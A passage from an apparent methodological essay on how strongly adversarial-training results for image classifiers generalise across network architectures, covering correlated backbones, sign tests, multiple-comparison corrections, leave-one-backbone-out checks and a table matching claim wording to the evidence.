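If results on the four residual networks in the CAS experiment had a correlation of 0.8, the networks would provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent architectures. Nobody has measured this correlation, but it can't be close to 1 for every method, since random masking in single-step training produced very different gains on PreAct ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10.

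Mamede and colleagues provide indirect evidence that related networks share weaknesses. They used AutoAttack to create images that fool one deepfake detector, then tested them on others. The attack succeeded 22.34 percentage points more often when the second detector had the same backbone as the first. When the backbones differed, it succeeded 3.73 points more often if both were convolutional networks or both were transformers. The detectors weren't adversarially trained, so the results don't show how strongly the gains from a training method would correlate across architectures.

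The formula also leaves out the error from a limited set of test images. If one network is right and the other wrong on 10% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.32 points from the choice of images alone. Testing more architectures on the same images may not reduce this error much, because an unusual set of images can favour the same method on all of them. A second test set would help reduce this error.

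A simpler calculation, the sign test, ignores the size of the gains and counts only how many are positive. If a method made no difference, each gain would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that k independent gains all have the same sign is then:

$$p = 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If every result is positive, the test gives a p-value of 0.25 for three architectures and 0.03 for six. Three positive results out of three are therefore weak evidence by this test, however large the gains, and it takes at least six architectures to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The gains in clean accuracy that Pang and colleagues found with eval mode on six architectures pass this test, although most of those networks are related.

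Testing several attacks and datasets on each architecture also makes false positives more likely. Six architectures and four attacks give 24 comparisons, and about one of them would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the method did nothing. Mamede and colleagues adjusted the p-values from their 19 tests with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest by 19, the next smallest by 18 and so on. Naming one main comparison in advance, such as the average gain under AutoAttack, also avoids the problem.

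### Leaving out one backbone at a time

An average can depend heavily on a single architecture. To check for this, Mamede and colleagues recalculated all their results six times, each time leaving out every detector with one of the six backbones. They had trained each backbone with two kinds of pre-training and five sets of manipulated images, so each recalculation left out ten of the 60 detectors.

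The main results held whichever backbone was left out. Sharing a backbone was still the strongest influence on how often images made with AutoAttack fooled a second detector. For a CW attack designed to withstand small rotations, shifts and noise, the strongest influences were still shared pre-training and shared training data. The smaller effects varied more.

Mamede and colleagues calculated standard errors by removing one detector at a time. Each removal leaves nine other detectors with the same backbone, so the standard errors may be too small for predictions about new backbones. Removing all the detectors that share a backbone gives a better idea of that uncertainty, although six backbones are still few. Mamede and colleagues also trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much the results varied between runs.

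Leaving out one architecture at a time also works as a check on a training method. CAT's average gain over TRADES is 1.26 points on its three architectures, and it stays between 0.99 and 1.47 whichever one is left out. The average difference between CAS and the leaderboard methods is −0.24, but it becomes −1.36 without ResNet-18 and +0.51 without WRN-28-10. Whether CAS appears better or worse on average therefore depends on which residual networks the researchers included.

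If a result holds no matter which one architecture is left out, that shows only that no single architecture in the sample is responsible for it. If all the networks are residual, this check can't show whether the result holds on MobileNet.

### When one architecture is enough

Testing on one architecture is often the right choice, because adversarial training takes a lot of compute and many new methods turn out not to work. Comparing 20 methods on ResNet-18 with three runs each takes 60 training runs, and on six architectures it takes 360. It makes sense to try all 20 on one network and repeat only the best few on others.

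Methods are easier to compare when they are tested on the same architecture, so a benchmark such as FastAT can support a claim about which methods work best on the architecture it uses.

Results from a single architecture cannot provide any estimate of τ, the variation between architectures. Fifty runs on ResNet-18 would measure the gain there very precisely but leave the gain on VGG-16 unknown. Screening on one architecture can also reject a method that would have worked well on others. Carlini and colleagues say that researchers whose defence is limited to one domain, such as images, should state this explicitly, and the same advice makes sense for architectures.

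### Wording that fits the evidence

The table suggests how strongly a researcher could word a claim after different experiments. It assumes that the attacks were strong, the researcher checked them on every architecture, and the gains were larger than the variation between runs.

| Experiment | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 only | "improves robust accuracy on ResNet-18" |
| Four residual networks, same baseline, all gains positive | "improves robust accuracy on the four residual networks we tested" |
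| ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNet, original settings, all gains positive | "improves robust accuracy on three different convolutional networks without retuning" |
| The same three, with equal tuning for method and baseline | "improves robust accuracy on three different convolutional networks when both methods are tuned equally" |
| Six or more varied architectures, average gain clearly above zero | "improves robust accuracy on average across architectures like these", with the range of gains |

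No experiment in the table supports the claim "works on any architecture". That claim needs both results on varied networks and a reason why the network's design cannot matter. A single reliable failure would disprove it, provided the researcher has ruled out poor settings and a faulty attack.

The published results for CAS support a narrower claim, that it scored higher on robustness than the leaderboard method on one of four residual networks and used less compute on three. Calling it "architecture-agnostic" is reasonable if the term means only that the method can run on any network without code changes. Many training methods, including PGD-AT and TRADES, are agnostic in that sense, which doesn't indicate how much robustness they add.
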